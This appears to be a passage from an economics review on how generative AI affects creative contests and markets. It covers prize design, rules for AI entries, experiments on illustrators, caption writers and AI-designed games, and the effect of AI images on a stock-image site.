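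Entry fees work in a similar way, since a person who submits 20 pieces pays 20 times. In the voting example, a fee of about $47 an entry would make both kinds of work pay the same per hour without any weight. Both would then pay only $5.26 an hour, so careful entrants would lose nearly half their earnings to the fee.

Separate categories limit the total that AI entries can win. An organiser with $1,000 might set aside $900 for human entries and $100 for AI entries. If there are nine human entries and each takes ten hours, each earns $100, or $10 an hour. AI entries that take half an hour pay better than that until there are 20 of them, when each earns $5, which is also $10 an hour. Further AI entries reduce the pay only for other AI entries. People who spend a long time on AI-assisted work lose most, because they compete directly with the half-hour entries.

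Several organisers judge AI work separately, in its own categories or competitions. The One Show's *Creative Use of AI* lists AI categories in an advertising and design competition that is normally for industry professionals. Four of these categories are also open to other people and accept work that no client commissioned, which makes it easier to enter something made quickly for the competition. Graphis' *AI Creative Awards* is a competition entirely for AI work. Graphic Competitions' *2026 AI Creativity Awards* (2026) describes another, with eight categories, in which every entrant must disclose the tools used and the parts that AI generated or changed. Artiver plans prizes of up to $2,000 for its AI art awards but may change the amounts depending on the quality of submissions and the sponsorship it finds.

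### Undeclared AI use

Weights and separate categories work only if organisers know which entries used AI, and a low weight gives entrants a reason to hide it. An AI entry that would earn $50 at full weight earns $5 if its maker declares it and the weight is 0.1. If the only punishment for hiding AI use is to lose the entry, declaring it pays better when:

chance of being caught > 1 − weight

With a half weight, the organisers have to catch more than half of undeclared AI entries, and with a weight of 0.1, more than 90 per cent. A heavier punishment, such as exclusion from later contests, would lower these figures.

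A ban gives declared AI entries a weight of zero, so an honest entrant has to work by hand. In the voting example, working by hand pays better per hour than hiding AI use only if the organisers catch more than 90 per cent of hidden AI entries. They also have to avoid accusing people who did the work themselves, since each false accusation lowers the return on honest effort.

Photography contests commonly ban AI-generated pictures. AI Directory's *World Press Photo bans AI-generated images, tightens editing rules* (2026) reports that World Press Photo, a leading photojournalism contest, accepts only pictures taken with a camera. LCE Group's *AI Policy* (2026) sets a similar ban for another photography competition, but states that no single method can prove where an image came from.

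Asking for evidence of the work can help even when detection is poor. Realm Makers' *Generative AI Policy for The Realm Awards and The Aurora Contest* requires entrants to these book awards to certify that no generative AI produced the text or graphics, and officials may ask for drafts, design files or contracts with illustrators. Someone who hid AI use would then have to fake the drafts. If that took four and a half hours, the half-hour entry in the voting example would take five hours and pay $10 an hour, no more than honest work. Hidden AI use would pay more per hour again if AI can fake the drafts quickly too.

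WSU (2026) tells the judges of a university business-plan competition to question each team about its customers, its figures and the alternatives it considered. It also tells them not to try to detect AI or mark a team down because its documents look polished. Teams then earn marks for their understanding, which takes longer to acquire, rather than for a document that AI can write in minutes. This approach suits contests with a few finalists in a room better than those with thousands of online entries.

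None of these rules gives a numerical weight for AI entries. None of the organisers appears to have published entry numbers, scores or hours worked separately for entries made with and without AI, so it is unknown whether separate categories or disclosure rules make anybody work longer.

### Payment for every entry

Some organisers pay everyone who submits an acceptable entry. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, did so in an essay contest about causes it might fund. The winner received $25,000, three runners-up $15,000 each and twenty honourable mentions $500 each. Every other good-faith entry earned $200.

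Two members of a team that received an honourable mention spent about 220 hours on their essay between them, and a third person also put in some time. Their $500 came to about $2.27 an hour. One member said they could have written up the research they already had in about 20 hours. That version would have been far worse, but it would still have earned $200, or $10 an hour. The other 200 hours brought in an extra $300, or $1.50 an hour.

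The team also spent those 200 hours for a chance at a much larger prize. To match $10 an hour over the full 220 hours, they would have needed an expected prize of $2,200. If the only possible prizes were $500 and $15,000, that would have required about a 12 per cent chance of winning the larger one. But the essay was also part of the team's job, and they planned to reuse much of it, so skipping the contest would have saved them only about 44 hours. The $500 came to about $11 for each of those hours.

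The entrant proposed taking $2,500 from each of the four top prizes to double the honourable mentions to $1,000. The team would then have earned about $4.55 an hour, still less than half the rate for the rough version. The contest's manager replied that the small payments were partly meant to attract good ideas that people had not fully polished. Paying $200 for 20 hours' work was reasonable for that purpose. It would be harder to defend if AI could produce an acceptable essay in an hour, because the contest would then be paying $200 an hour for work that involved no research.

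### One large prize or several smaller ones

Without a flat payment, organisers must still decide how to divide the prize money. A single prize gives contestants a reason to aim for something exceptional, but most of them will earn nothing. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, tested this in a contest run with Thermo Fisher Scientific, a life sciences company, in Baja California, Mexico. Employees of technology firms and local students had 54 hours to design a digital way for small clinics and laboratories to access expensive medical equipment.

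The contest had 132 entrants (93 individuals and 39 teams). The researchers randomly assigned half of them to compete for one prize of $15,000. The other half competed for ten prizes totalling the same amount, from $6,000 for first place to $600 each for fifth to tenth. Judges who didn't know which group a project came from then marked the 42 submitted projects.

About a third of entrants submitted a project in either group, so the single prize didn't noticeably put people off. Projects in the single-prize group scored 3.2 for novelty on a five-point ranking scale, compared with 2.6 in the ten-prize group. If the prize structure had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Overall quality was also higher, at 2.8 against 2.4, but that gap could easily be chance. Most of the gain in novelty came from teams. The study had only 42 projects and about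 half as many entrants as planned, so the result needs support from other studies.

Bol and colleagues randomly offered online workers either one prize of $100 or ten prizes of $10. The ten-prize groups produced slightly more ideas, 276 against 251, but put less effort into them. Their ideas were about as useful, but on average about 8 per cent less novel and creative. The four groups shared $400 for 527 ideas. At 11 minutes an idea, that is about $4 an hour, half of what the same workers had earned for the recruitment survey.

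The logo contests show when competition for a single prize becomes excessive. Gross examined 122 of them from late 2013 in detail. On average, a contest offered about $250 and attracted 33 designers and 96 designs, so if every client paid, a designer could expect about $7.50 per contest. Gross used image-comparison software to measure how much each new design differed from the same designer's earlier ones. Clients posted ratings at unpredictable times, so Gross could compare what designers did after seeing a rival's top rating with what they did when that rating had not yet appeared.

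Designers who had received five stars often played safe by submitting a near copy of their top-rated design when no rival had five stars. They were most likely to submit something original when exactly one rival had five stars, with a probability of 52 per cent. With three or more such rivals, the probability that they would stop submitting approached 70 per cent. Original designs were also worth the risk. When professional designers re-marked the five-star logos on a ten-point scale, they gave the original ones higher marks on average but disagreed about them more.

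A flood of poor AI logos should therefore matter little to a skilled designer, since a thousand one-star designs matter less than one good rival. A few excellent AI logos could matter a lot, because each adds a top-rated rival and the designers most able to beat them may leave. This is an inference from three studies of contests between people, none of whom had generative AI.

The best prize structure also depends on what the organiser wants. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) shows that in a very large contest between similar people, an organiser can sometimes get the most total effort by setting a minimum standard and drawing the winners at random from everyone who reaches it. With a lottery, people who would give up if only the best could win still have a reason to try. If judges measure performance poorly, giving the prizes to the best performers works better.

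Suppose 100 people reach the standard and each has an equal chance of winning one of ten $1,000 prizes. Each person can expect $100, so reaching the standard is worthwhile if it takes less than $100 worth of time. Nobody has a reason to do more than reach the standard, so an organiser using this rule depends heavily on where it is set. If contestants can reach it with AI in half an hour, they will spend only half an hour.

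### When AI does the mechanical work

Contestants can also combine careful and quick work in one entry. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, model this choice for machine-learning contests, in which people build software that makes predictions and the most accurate software wins. Creative effort means finding an approach that fits the problem, and more able contestants get more out of it. Mechanical effort means running standard tools and trying one setting after another, which helps everyone equally. The organiser wants creative solutions that will be useful on later problems, but sees only the score:

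score = gain from creative effort (greater with ability) + gain from mechanical effort (greater with AI)

The actual score also includes some luck, but a simplified example without it shows what happens as AI improves. Two contestants each have four hours, which they split between creative and mechanical work to score the most points. Successive hours of creative work add 10, 8, 6 and 4 points for the stronger contestant, and 5, 4, 3 and 2 for the weaker one. Successive hours of mechanical work add the same points for either contestant: 7, 5, 3 and 1 without AI, 14, 10, 6 and 2 with moderate AI, and 40, 30, 20 and 12 with powerful AI.

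| AI tools | Stronger: creative hours | Stronger: score | Weaker: creative hours | Weaker: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 31 | 2 | 21 |
| Moderate | 2 | 42 | 1 | 35 |
| Powerful | 0 | 102 | 0 | 102 |

Qiu and colleagues prove that their model has a threshold above which scores rise while creative work disappears, and the ranking eventually no longer reflects ability. Below the threshold, competition leads the least able contestants to add only mechanical effort, while more able ones add creative effort, compared with working on the same problem without a prize.

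They propose widening the gaps between prizes, which leads more people to do creative work. They argue that organisers may need to offer more generous and more unequal prizes as AI gets better, even though the task has become easier. But their proof covers only changes that widen some gaps without narrowing any others, such as moving money from a flat payment for every entrant into the top prize. If more than ten people enter, replacing ten $10 prizes with one $100 prize falls outside the proof, because it removes the gap between tenth and eleventh place. Support for a single prize over ten therefore comes more from the experiments than from this theorem.

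The paper's claims about AI have changed since its first version in April 2026. That version had no measure of AI capability in its model and suggested that creative effort might become more valuable as AI took over routine work. The September version adds a measure of AI capability. In that model, better AI reduces the range of people who do any creative work when there is no competition. The September version also introduces the threshold.

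The main evidence also changed between the April and September versions. In April, Qiu and colleagues inferred effort from whether a contestant's scores rose steadily or jumped about. In September, they used a language model to classify the techniques in nearly 1,500 programs that contestants had shared from 28 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning platform. The average program had about 13 mechanical techniques and one creative one. After adjusting for differences between contests, expert coders used 0.4 more creative techniques than other people, or almost 50% more, and about the same number of mechanical ones.

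That fits the model's account of who does creative work, but it can't test the predictions about AI, because the contests ran between 2010 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Only about 3 per cent of entries came with shared code, and the contestants who shared it may be unusual. The classification is also uncertain. When a stronger language model checked the techniques labelled creative, its labels matched about 63 per cent of the time.

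### Shortlists when anyone can submit

Organisers can also decide who competes. In *When Everyone Can Submit*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that competition on Kaggle and the freelance site Freelancer rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and ask how many people an organiser should admit. In their model, the organiser ranks everyone who registers by ability, admits the top few and announces the ability level of the person who just missed the cut. The finalists start work only after this announcement.

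If the aim is to get the best possible winning entry from a very large field, the answer is two finalists and a single prize. The best performance, as a share of what the most able contestant could produce by spending the whole prize on the work, is:

best performance = number of finalists ÷ (2 × number of finalists − 1)

With no shortlist, the figure for the best entry is 50 per cent. It rises to 53 per cent with ten finalists, 56 per cent with five and 67 per cent with two, so a two-person final improves the best entry by a third. Each of the two finalists knows that the other is strong and that nobody else can win. The result fits the logo contests, where top-rated designers were most likely to try something original when they faced exactly one top-rated rival.

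Total performance is the same for any number of finalists, because the finalists' extra work exactly offsets the work the others no longer do. A shortlist of two therefore saves time for the contestants it leaves out, who would have lost anyway, and gives the judges two entries to read instead of hundreds. These results assume that each extra unit of performance takes a contestant as much effort as the one before. In some small contests, a longer shortlist works better.

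The organiser also has to know who is able before anyone has done the work. Liu and colleagues suggest using past results and ratings. In their simulations, a two-person final still beat an open contest when random error made up 40 per cent of the ability measure. But newcomers have no past results, so a contest that relied on past results would shut out many of the people whom AI has made able to compete. Asking for a sample of work would let newcomers in, but AI can make the sample too. If the tools let weak and strong contestants produce equally good samples, the organiser will be choosing finalists more or less at random.

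## Experiments on how long creators work and what buyers will pay

The models of when to stop improving a piece assume that creators notice when further work adds little, and then stop. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* by recording 219 professional and student artists in China as they drew. They used the recordings to plot a quality curve, which shows a piece's quality against the time spent on it, for work with and without AI.

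### The illustrators' experiment

Each artist illustrated two short passages from well-known novels in one day, with up to 150 minutes for each. Everybody drew the first picture without AI. Chen and colleagues then gave 168 randomly chosen artists half an hour of training and free access to Tiamat, an image generator comparable to Midjourney but designed for Chinese. The other 51 artists, the control group, drew the second picture without AI. Seventy-nine per cent of those with access used the tool.

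The artists got 100 yuan (about $14) for taking part and competed for eight prizes on each task, from 2,000 to 10,000 yuan. Each could enter only one picture per task, so finishing early brought free time but no extra money. Twelve professors and industry professionals served as judges, and at least five of them scored each picture from 0 to 100. They didn't know who had made a picture or whether AI was involved. They also scored snapshots taken from the recordings at 15-minute intervals, and no judge saw the same picture at two stages.

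With AI, the average picture reached 53 points in 15 minutes, a score the same artists had needed 60 minutes to reach by hand. The gains with AI then slowed, and by the end of the first hour they were too small to distinguish from zero. Handmade pictures kept improving measurably for about two hours. Among artists who worked for the full 150 minutes, pictures made with and without AI received similar scores.

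Access to AI cut the time spent on the second picture by 24 minutes on average, after allowing for the change in the control group. About a fifth of the artists with access didn't use the tool, so those who did probably saved closer to 30 minutes. When working by hand, most artists had continued until about the time limit. With AI available, many still did, but another large group finished after about an hour, which is when the curve went flat.

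The final pictures were slightly better on average, by 0.15 standard deviations, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four. The share of poor pictures fell and the share of very good ones rose. Among the artists with access, 77 per cent spent less time on their second picture than on their first. Of the same artists, 64 per cent got a higher score on the second picture and 36 per cent got a lower one.

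On average, then, these artists behaved like the illustrator with a single commission in the one-piece model, who saves time and delivers about the same quality. None of them could use the saved time to enter another picture, so the experiment does not show what happens when creators can sell as many pieces as they like. The models predict more careless work in that case.

### Did stopping early make the pictures worse?

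Chen and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that for 36 per cent of the artists, the flatter curve weakened motivation enough to outweigh the tool's help. Most of these artists (30 per cent of the full sample) also spent less time on their work, which the researchers interpret as deliberately giving up quality to finish sooner.

The figures support this less well than they seem to. An artist's scores vary from one picture to the next anyway. In the control group, the correlation between first and second scores was only 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no connection. If AI had made no difference and the second picture was no harder than the first, about half the artists would have scored lower the second time. Only 36 per cent did, and some of them would have without AI.

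Of the artists who scored lower, 83 per cent had spent less time than before, but so had 73 per cent of those who scored higher. An extra ten minutes was associated with about 0.3 more points when artists worked by hand, but time spent was unrelated to final score when they used AI. An artist who stopped after an hour with AI therefore probably lost little, though gains too small to measure in any 15 minutes could still add up over the next 90.

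There is better evidence that artists respond to the curve. When a quarter of an hour's work brought 10 points less improvement, they were 3 percentage points more likely to stop afterwards. This was about the same with AI as without it. So artists using AI seem to have cared about quality as much as before, and to have stopped sooner because further work achieved less.

Chen and colleagues call the flattening "a mathematical inevitability" if reaching excellence still takes as long as it used to. But better tools may shorten that time. The version of Tiamat that the artists used in August and September 2024 produced a detailed picture quickly, but the artists had to refine it themselves. A generator that could also redraw one hand or change one expression on request would speed up the refinement, and the curve might then keep rising.

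The order of the tasks also matters, because the AI task always came second. Comparison with the control group corrects the averages for tiredness and practice, but the figures of 77, 64 and 36 per cent come from the AI group alone and are uncorrected. That group was also trained before the second picture, which lengthened the day and gave the artists another reason to finish early. Because the control group had only 51 artists, the estimate for average quality is imprecise and is compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of about 0.4 standard deviations.

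The quality curves are based on even fewer people, because 73 of the 219 artists had no usable recording. Artists with a recording were older on average (24.9 years against 22.5) but similar in most other respects. The missing recordings don't affect the estimates of average time and final quality, which cover both groups in full.

Among artists who used AI, the correlation between their first scores, for handmade work, and their second scores, for work made with AI, was 0.13. A contest organiser who chose finalists by their earlier handmade work would therefore learn little about who would do best with AI.

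Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, found a similarly weak link between effort and results. People who used an AI assistant intensively did well on the task however much time and effort they put in, but they did substantially better on a follow-up only if they had also worked hard at the original task. Quick work with AI may therefore pay as well as slow work today but leave the creator less skilled.

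### How pay affects the use of AI

The illustrators all worked for the same prizes, but Han and Yi (2026) varied the pay in *薪酬结构对大语言模型采纳及劳动生产率的影响*. In a laboratory at Peking University, 289 people, mostly students, edited a faulty press release, predicted which of two videos would get more views, and divided a charity's budget among four projects. About 70 per cent of them could pay 0.25 yuan a task to consult a language model.

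Some participants received a flat sum for reaching an easy standard. Others earned more the better they did, and a third group competed in a tournament that ranked them in groups of ten and paid them by rank. People on flat pay used the AI in 45 per cent of tasks, compared with about 15 percentage points more under performance pay and about 12 points more in the tournament. So the people with the most reason to do well used AI more, which is some evidence against the idea that people use it mainly to do less work.

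Flat pay encouraged some people to do the minimum, with or without AI. One participant skipped the AI because their own answer would pass and the fee for using it would reduce their pay. Another used the AI to get an acceptable answer quickly and saw no point in improving that answer. Creators working towards the guaranteed payment in Meta's Creator Fast Track have much the same incentive.

Access to AI raised scores by 0.41 standard deviations under flat pay, 0.71 under performance pay and 0.81 in the tournament, after adjusting for differences between participants and sessions. The tournament's advantage over flat pay is clearer than that of performance pay, but it shrinks from 0.40 to 0.10 without the adjustment. Editing was the only task much like creative work, and its score depended mainly on how many planted errors people corrected.

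The tournament seemed to encourage AI use mainly among people who expected few others to use it. One participant chose to work without the AI, reasoning that it would probably give the answer most people would give and that a different answer had a better chance of standing out.

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested what happens when pay rewards originality. They asked 200 people to write a short story of 250 to 350 words and another 400 to write a short sales pitch for a camera. Half of each group had an AI chatbot and had to use it at least once. Half could win a bonus if their entry ranked among the most original. The rest earned a bonus if their entry met a set standard of technical quality.

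Most people who had the chatbot asked it for at least one complete draft (91 per cent of story writers and 83 per cent of pitch writers). How they used the drafts depended partly on the pay. In the median pitch, 87 per cent of three-word sequences came from the AI when the bonus was for quality, compared with 67 per cent when it was for originality. The pitches written for originality were also more varied on six of the seven measures that Jo and Raghavan relied on most. For stories, the difference mostly pointed the same way but could have been chance.

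The bonus for originality slightly lowered technical quality, as scored by a language model. It also didn't fully undo the effect of AI, since people with the chatbot still wrote more alike than people without it. Only one of the two bonuses was a competition, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rewarding originality from the effect of having rivals.

The chatbot saved the story writers little time. Those who used it spent 18.6 minutes writing, compared with 20.6 minutes for those working alone. Jo and Raghavan suggest that the bonuses discouraged people from rushing, and that reading and revising the drafts also took time. The writers may also have had less time to save than the people in the illustrators' experiment, since 300 words don't take long to type and they had to spend at least five minutes on the task.

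*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that many users in earlier experiments pasted in the AI's answers, so some of the productivity gains may come from handing the task to the AI. Jo and Raghavan's pitch writers also did a good deal of this, but those with a reason to be original did less.

Paying for quality also changes how AI raises hourly earnings. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), consultants, data analysts and managers earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work and another $15 if it was graded highly. AI raised their earnings by about $1.06 a minute, or $64 an hour. Of that, 56 cents a minute came from working faster and 50 cents from earning the bonus more often. Without the bonus, they would have gained only from working faster. These weren't creative tasks, but the same calculation applies to an illustrator whose client pays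 extra for excellent work.

The choice of judge can also matter. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 photographs, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent. They told about half the writers that a graduate student would judge the captions, and told the rest that ChatGPT would.

People who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters versus 229) in less time (85 seconds versus 94). For a given length, their captions were worse by 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations, depending on the grader. People in this group were nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, but that doesn't explain the lower quality, because captions written with outside help tended to be better.

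Writers competed only against others with the same judge, so the average bonus was 30 cents a caption in both groups. That comes to about $11.50 an hour for people with a human judge and $12.70 for people with an AI judge. Grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with three graduate students. A contest that uses AI to sift thousands of entries could save a lot of money, and it could also receive longer and more hurried entries if this result carries over.

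### Motivation after AI use

Many creators work partly for enjoyment. If using AI makes unaided work feel dull, they might give up careful work by hand even when it pays the same as work done with AI.

Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, reported on four experiments in which 3,500 people did office writing tasks, such as Facebook posts, emails and performance reviews. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did the second alone. On the second task, their interest in the work for its own sake fell by 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. These are people's own ratings after short tasks, and they don't show that anyone worked less. The results also may not apply to creative work such as painting, which people may enjoy more than office tasks.

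Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment that measured behaviour as well as feelings. In it, 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands rated three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but half were told that a marketing professional had written them and half that AI had. Participants could then suggest their own slogan without pay. About 26 per cent did so, and the AI label lowered the share by 3.4 percentage points, or roughly an eighth.

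The participants hadn't used AI themselves, so the drop came only from believing that AI had already done the creative part. They also rated the AI-labelled slogans as less creative and persuasive, so a belief that the AI's work was better doesn't explain the drop. But writing an unpaid slogan is a small task, and someone with a commission to finish has a stronger reason to keep working.

How people divide the work with AI may matter more than whether they use it. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compared several ways of sharing a writing task with AI. More than one saved time, but giving people a passive role in the early creative stage could make them less satisfied and the writing worse. These effects could be greater for more skilled writers. An obvious remedy is to let people come up with the ideas and leave the production to AI.

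### A market for computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested that division of labour in a market with real money. Across three studies, 1,025 participants designed or bought simple computer games. In the first study, 296 people each designed three games by sending instructions to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and had three rounds of changes. They had to play the latest version before each new instruction.

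Conlon and Schwardmann also gave a language model the same kind of plain game and asked it, with the same request each time, to make the game more creative, engaging and fun. The model wrote one paragraph of ideas, which went to the same coding agent. Nobody tested the result or asked for changes.

Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the plain one. A computer drew a random price, and if it was below the buyer's maximum, the buyer paid that price and got the redesigned game. Buyers had no reason to understate what a game was worth to them, since a lower maximum couldn't get them a lower price. The human designers received each buyer's stated maximum as a bonus, so a more appealing game earned them more.

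Buyers offered an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for those that people had directed, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In the second study, 180 professionals (51 who worked in video games, 70 graphic designers and 59 online content creators) designed games under the same rules. In the third study, another 549 people, who had designed nothing, acted as buyers and valued the professionals' games 0.16 standard deviations lower than the AI's.

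These buyers also rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished than those of professionals or amateurs, though professionals did better than amateurs. At the top of the price range, buyers still offered more for the AI's games than for those of the best human designers, although not every difference was statistically clear.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the AI won partly because it produced more ideas. Amateurs wrote about 60 words of instructions per game and professionals 89, while the AI wrote 235. People find it tiring to think of ideas and judge them, but a language model can produce a long list in seconds.

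The result suggests that little human effort doesn't necessarily mean low quality. Buyers preferred the AI's games even though the people had tried out and revised their own, while the AI's took almost no human work beyond a single request used for all 297. A creator who sold such games would earn more for each one and spend almost no time on it, at least until other people did the same.

But the experiment doesn't test work made without AI, because the same coding agent wrote the software for every game. It compares AI with human direction to AI without it. A designer who could draw the characters or adjust the speed of the blocks by hand had no chance to do so. The professionals also had little time. Their median session lasted 50 minutes and covered three games and many questions, which leaves less than 17 minutes a game. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to ordinary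 creative jobs and are less sure about markets dominated by stars, such as music and books.

The designers did not expect this result. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs predicted that buyers would offer 9 cents more for their own game than for the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the idea, before playing the game. People who overestimate what their own input adds will keep putting in hours after it has stopped paying, so creators may be slower to switch than the models predict.

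Watching the AI made people's next games more fun, creative and polished, but buyers didn't offer clearly more for them. The designers were also slightly less proud of these games, by 0.14 standard deviations. The amateurs found about 87 per cent of their design sessions at least moderately enjoyable.

### Do buyers pay more for human-made work?

Many experiments have found that people prefer work they believe a person made. Researchers usually show everyone the same piece and change only the label. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) summarises this research and reports that an "AI" label lowers people's liking for a painting and their ratings of its beauty, depth and worth, with similar effects for music. Explanations include respect for the maker's effort and a sense of connection with another human mind.

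Conlon and Schwardmann found no such preference among their buyers. They told some buyers whether a human or the AI had designed each game and left others to guess. Buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they had to guess and 6.0 cents more when they were told, a difference well within what chance would produce. Buyers remembered the label correctly for 93 per cent of games, so they had paid attention to it. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer also made no measurable difference.

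The estimate isn't precise enough to rule out a small preference for human work. The labels could have narrowed the gap between offers for the AI's games and for human-directed games by as much as six or seven cents, nearly a fifth of the average price of a human-directed game. In the first study alone, the gap narrowed from about 12 cents to about 7, though that could also be chance. But even with the labels, buyers clearly offered more for the AI's games.

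One likely reason for the conflict with earlier research is that the "human" label meant something different in this experiment. In most label experiments, people choose between a human maker and a machine, but in the game market the label described someone who had worked with an AI. A buyer who would pay extra for a hand-painted portrait has less reason to pay extra for a game someone made by sending three messages to a coding agent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what buyers would pay for a game made entirely by people.

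The purchase was also different. A painting can hang on a wall for years, and its owner may like knowing who painted it. The game buyers got a minute or so of play, and mostly needed to know whether it would be fun. Money may also matter, because people lose nothing by giving an AI-labelled picture a low rating, while buyers who turn down a better game have to play a worse one.

Surveys have the same weakness as ratings. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work. They didn't have to buy anything, and the figure counts someone who would pay 1 per cent more the same as someone who would pay double. The paper also cites an experiment in which people valued human-made art more highly but did not mark AI art down. If this is the general pattern, a picture of unknown origin loses no value, and creators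 who work by hand will have to prove it to earn any premium.

The size of the premium matters because AI saves so much time. The artists in the illustrators' experiment took 60 minutes by hand to reach a score that took 15 minutes with AI. If creators can sell every picture of that standard, a handmade one has to sell for four times the price to earn them the same per hour. If each picture, whether handmade or made with AI, also needs an hour of setup, the multiple falls to 1.6.

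## Evidence from markets for pictures

Few creators can sell every picture they make, so how well quick AI-generated pictures pay depends on how many sell. Each sale may also take one away from someone who works without AI. Both effects should be visible on stock-image sites, which license ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists, because AI-generated pictures arrived there fast and in huge numbers. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that people uploaded more than 300 million AI images to Adobe Stock in three years, while photographers took 20 years to upload that many photographs.

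### A stock-image site that admitted AI

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock-image sites, which they don't name. In December 2022 the site announced that it would let artists sell AI-generated images, and the policy took effect about six months later. Artists had to label any image made wholly or partly with AI, and those who lied risked losing their accounts. Because of copyright concerns, the site still barred AI from pictures of real brands and pictures for news.

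That exception gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group for a difference-in-differences estimate. They treated each narrow search term, such as "tennis ball", as a separate market, and followed about 1,450 markets that were open to AI images and 395 brand-name markets that were not. Together these markets held 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists.

Suppose monthly uploads went from 100 to 189 in the open markets, and from 100 to 80 in the closed ones. Without AI images, the open markets would presumably have dropped to 80 as well. Since 189 is 2.36 times 80, the estimate is that the policy raised uploads by 136 per cent. (The upload numbers are invented, but 136 per cent is the actual estimate.)

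The method works only if both groups of markets would have changed in similar ways without the policy. They had done so before it, which supports this assumption. A harder problem is that artists can move between markets. If someone switches from photographing tennis balls to Starbucks cups, uploads rise in the closed markets, and the fall in the open ones looks bigger than it was. Goldberg and Lam gave more weight to closed markets whose pictures were least like those in the open ones, and got largely the same results.

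Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, presented the newest estimates:

| Effect of admitting AI images | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality | +10% | +2% |

So buyers did want the AI images. On these estimates, a market that would otherwise have had 100 new images and 100 sales has 236 new images and 182 sales. AI accounts for 151 of the images (about 64 per cent) and 110 of the sales (about 60 per cent). These figures are rough because they combine separate estimates.

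People who worked without AI sold 72 images instead of 100 and uploaded 85 instead of 100, so they made 15 per cent fewer sales per upload. Goldberg gives the fall in their sales rate as 5 per cent, but the 2025 version measured it in percentage points, from an average of about 33 per cent. If the new figure is also in percentage points, it too amounts to a fall of about 15 per cent.

The number of artists working without AI fell by more than their output did, so average uploads per remaining artist rose by about 20 per cent, while average sales stayed about the same. These artists may have worked harder for the same sales, or the people who left may never have uploaded much, which would also raise the average. These totals can't show which happened. In the 2025 version, sales of human-made images also became concentrated among fewer artists.

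The estimates have changed considerably in size between versions, but not in direction. The 2025 figures implied that the number of active artists rose by 89 per cent and sales by 48 per cent, while the new figures are 47 and 82 per cent.

### Better pictures, or more saleable ones?

The quality of human-made images rose, which suggests that the weaker artists left. One of the researchers told Waikar (2025) that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave" in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*.

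"Quality" here, though, means only how closely a picture resembles pictures that used to sell. For the 2025 version, Goldberg and Lam trained a program on images from before the policy to predict which ones would sell. Given one image that had sold and one that hadn't, it could pick the right one about 72 per cent of the time. An AI image made in two minutes can therefore score higher than a careful picture of something unusual.

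In 2025 they concluded that AI images made the selection more varied, because many of them differed from what each market had offered before. Goldberg now reports that AI images are heavily concentrated in a small part of the range of possible images, which may limit their value, and that people working without AI have moved into niches. These findings could both be right if the first few AI images of a new kind widen the choice and hundreds more like them add very little.

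Some of the older results show where work without AI declined least. Pictures of people need signed permission from the person shown, which is awkward to get for an AI-generated face. In markets for pictures of people, the number of artists working without AI fell by about 20 per cent, compared with 24 per cent elsewhere. Market size made a bigger difference, with human-made uploads falling by about 13 per cent in smaller markets and 25 per cent in larger ones. However, the artists who stayed in smaller markets saw a bigger drop in the share of their images that sold.

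The study provides better evidence on income than most research on AI and pictures, because the site charges the same price for every image and pays the artist a third. On a $30 monthly plan for ten images, each image a customer uses earns its maker about $1 a month. Royalties on new human-made images therefore probably fell by about as much as sales, which fell 28 per cent. But for most of their analysis, Goldberg and Lam knew only whether an image had ever sold, so repeat sales are missing. They also had no data on the hours artists worked or what they earned elsewhere, and artists who took up AI may have made up the loss.

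Comparing markets on one site also can't detect a loss that hits all of them equally. MarketBeat, a financial news site, reported that Adobe's separate stock-image business, worth about $450 million, was shrinking faster than expected in early 2026. One possible reason is that customers now generate their own pictures. If so, contributors are losing sales whether or not they use AI, and the table wouldn't show that loss.

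### Illustrators who did not take up AI

Pixiv is a site where people can look at drawings in the style of Japanese comics and animation for free. Creators use it to attract an audience, and some then sell subscriptions, commissioned drawings or printed books. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) analysed 10.5 million posts that established creators uploaded between April 2021 and March 2023.

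NovelAI launched an image generator in October 2022 that was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4 per cent of new comics. A comic's characters need to look the same from panel to panel, but the generator changed details such as clothing from one picture to the next. Kim and colleagues could therefore compare 675,000 illustrators, who faced a lot of AI competition, with 60,000 comic artists, who faced little.

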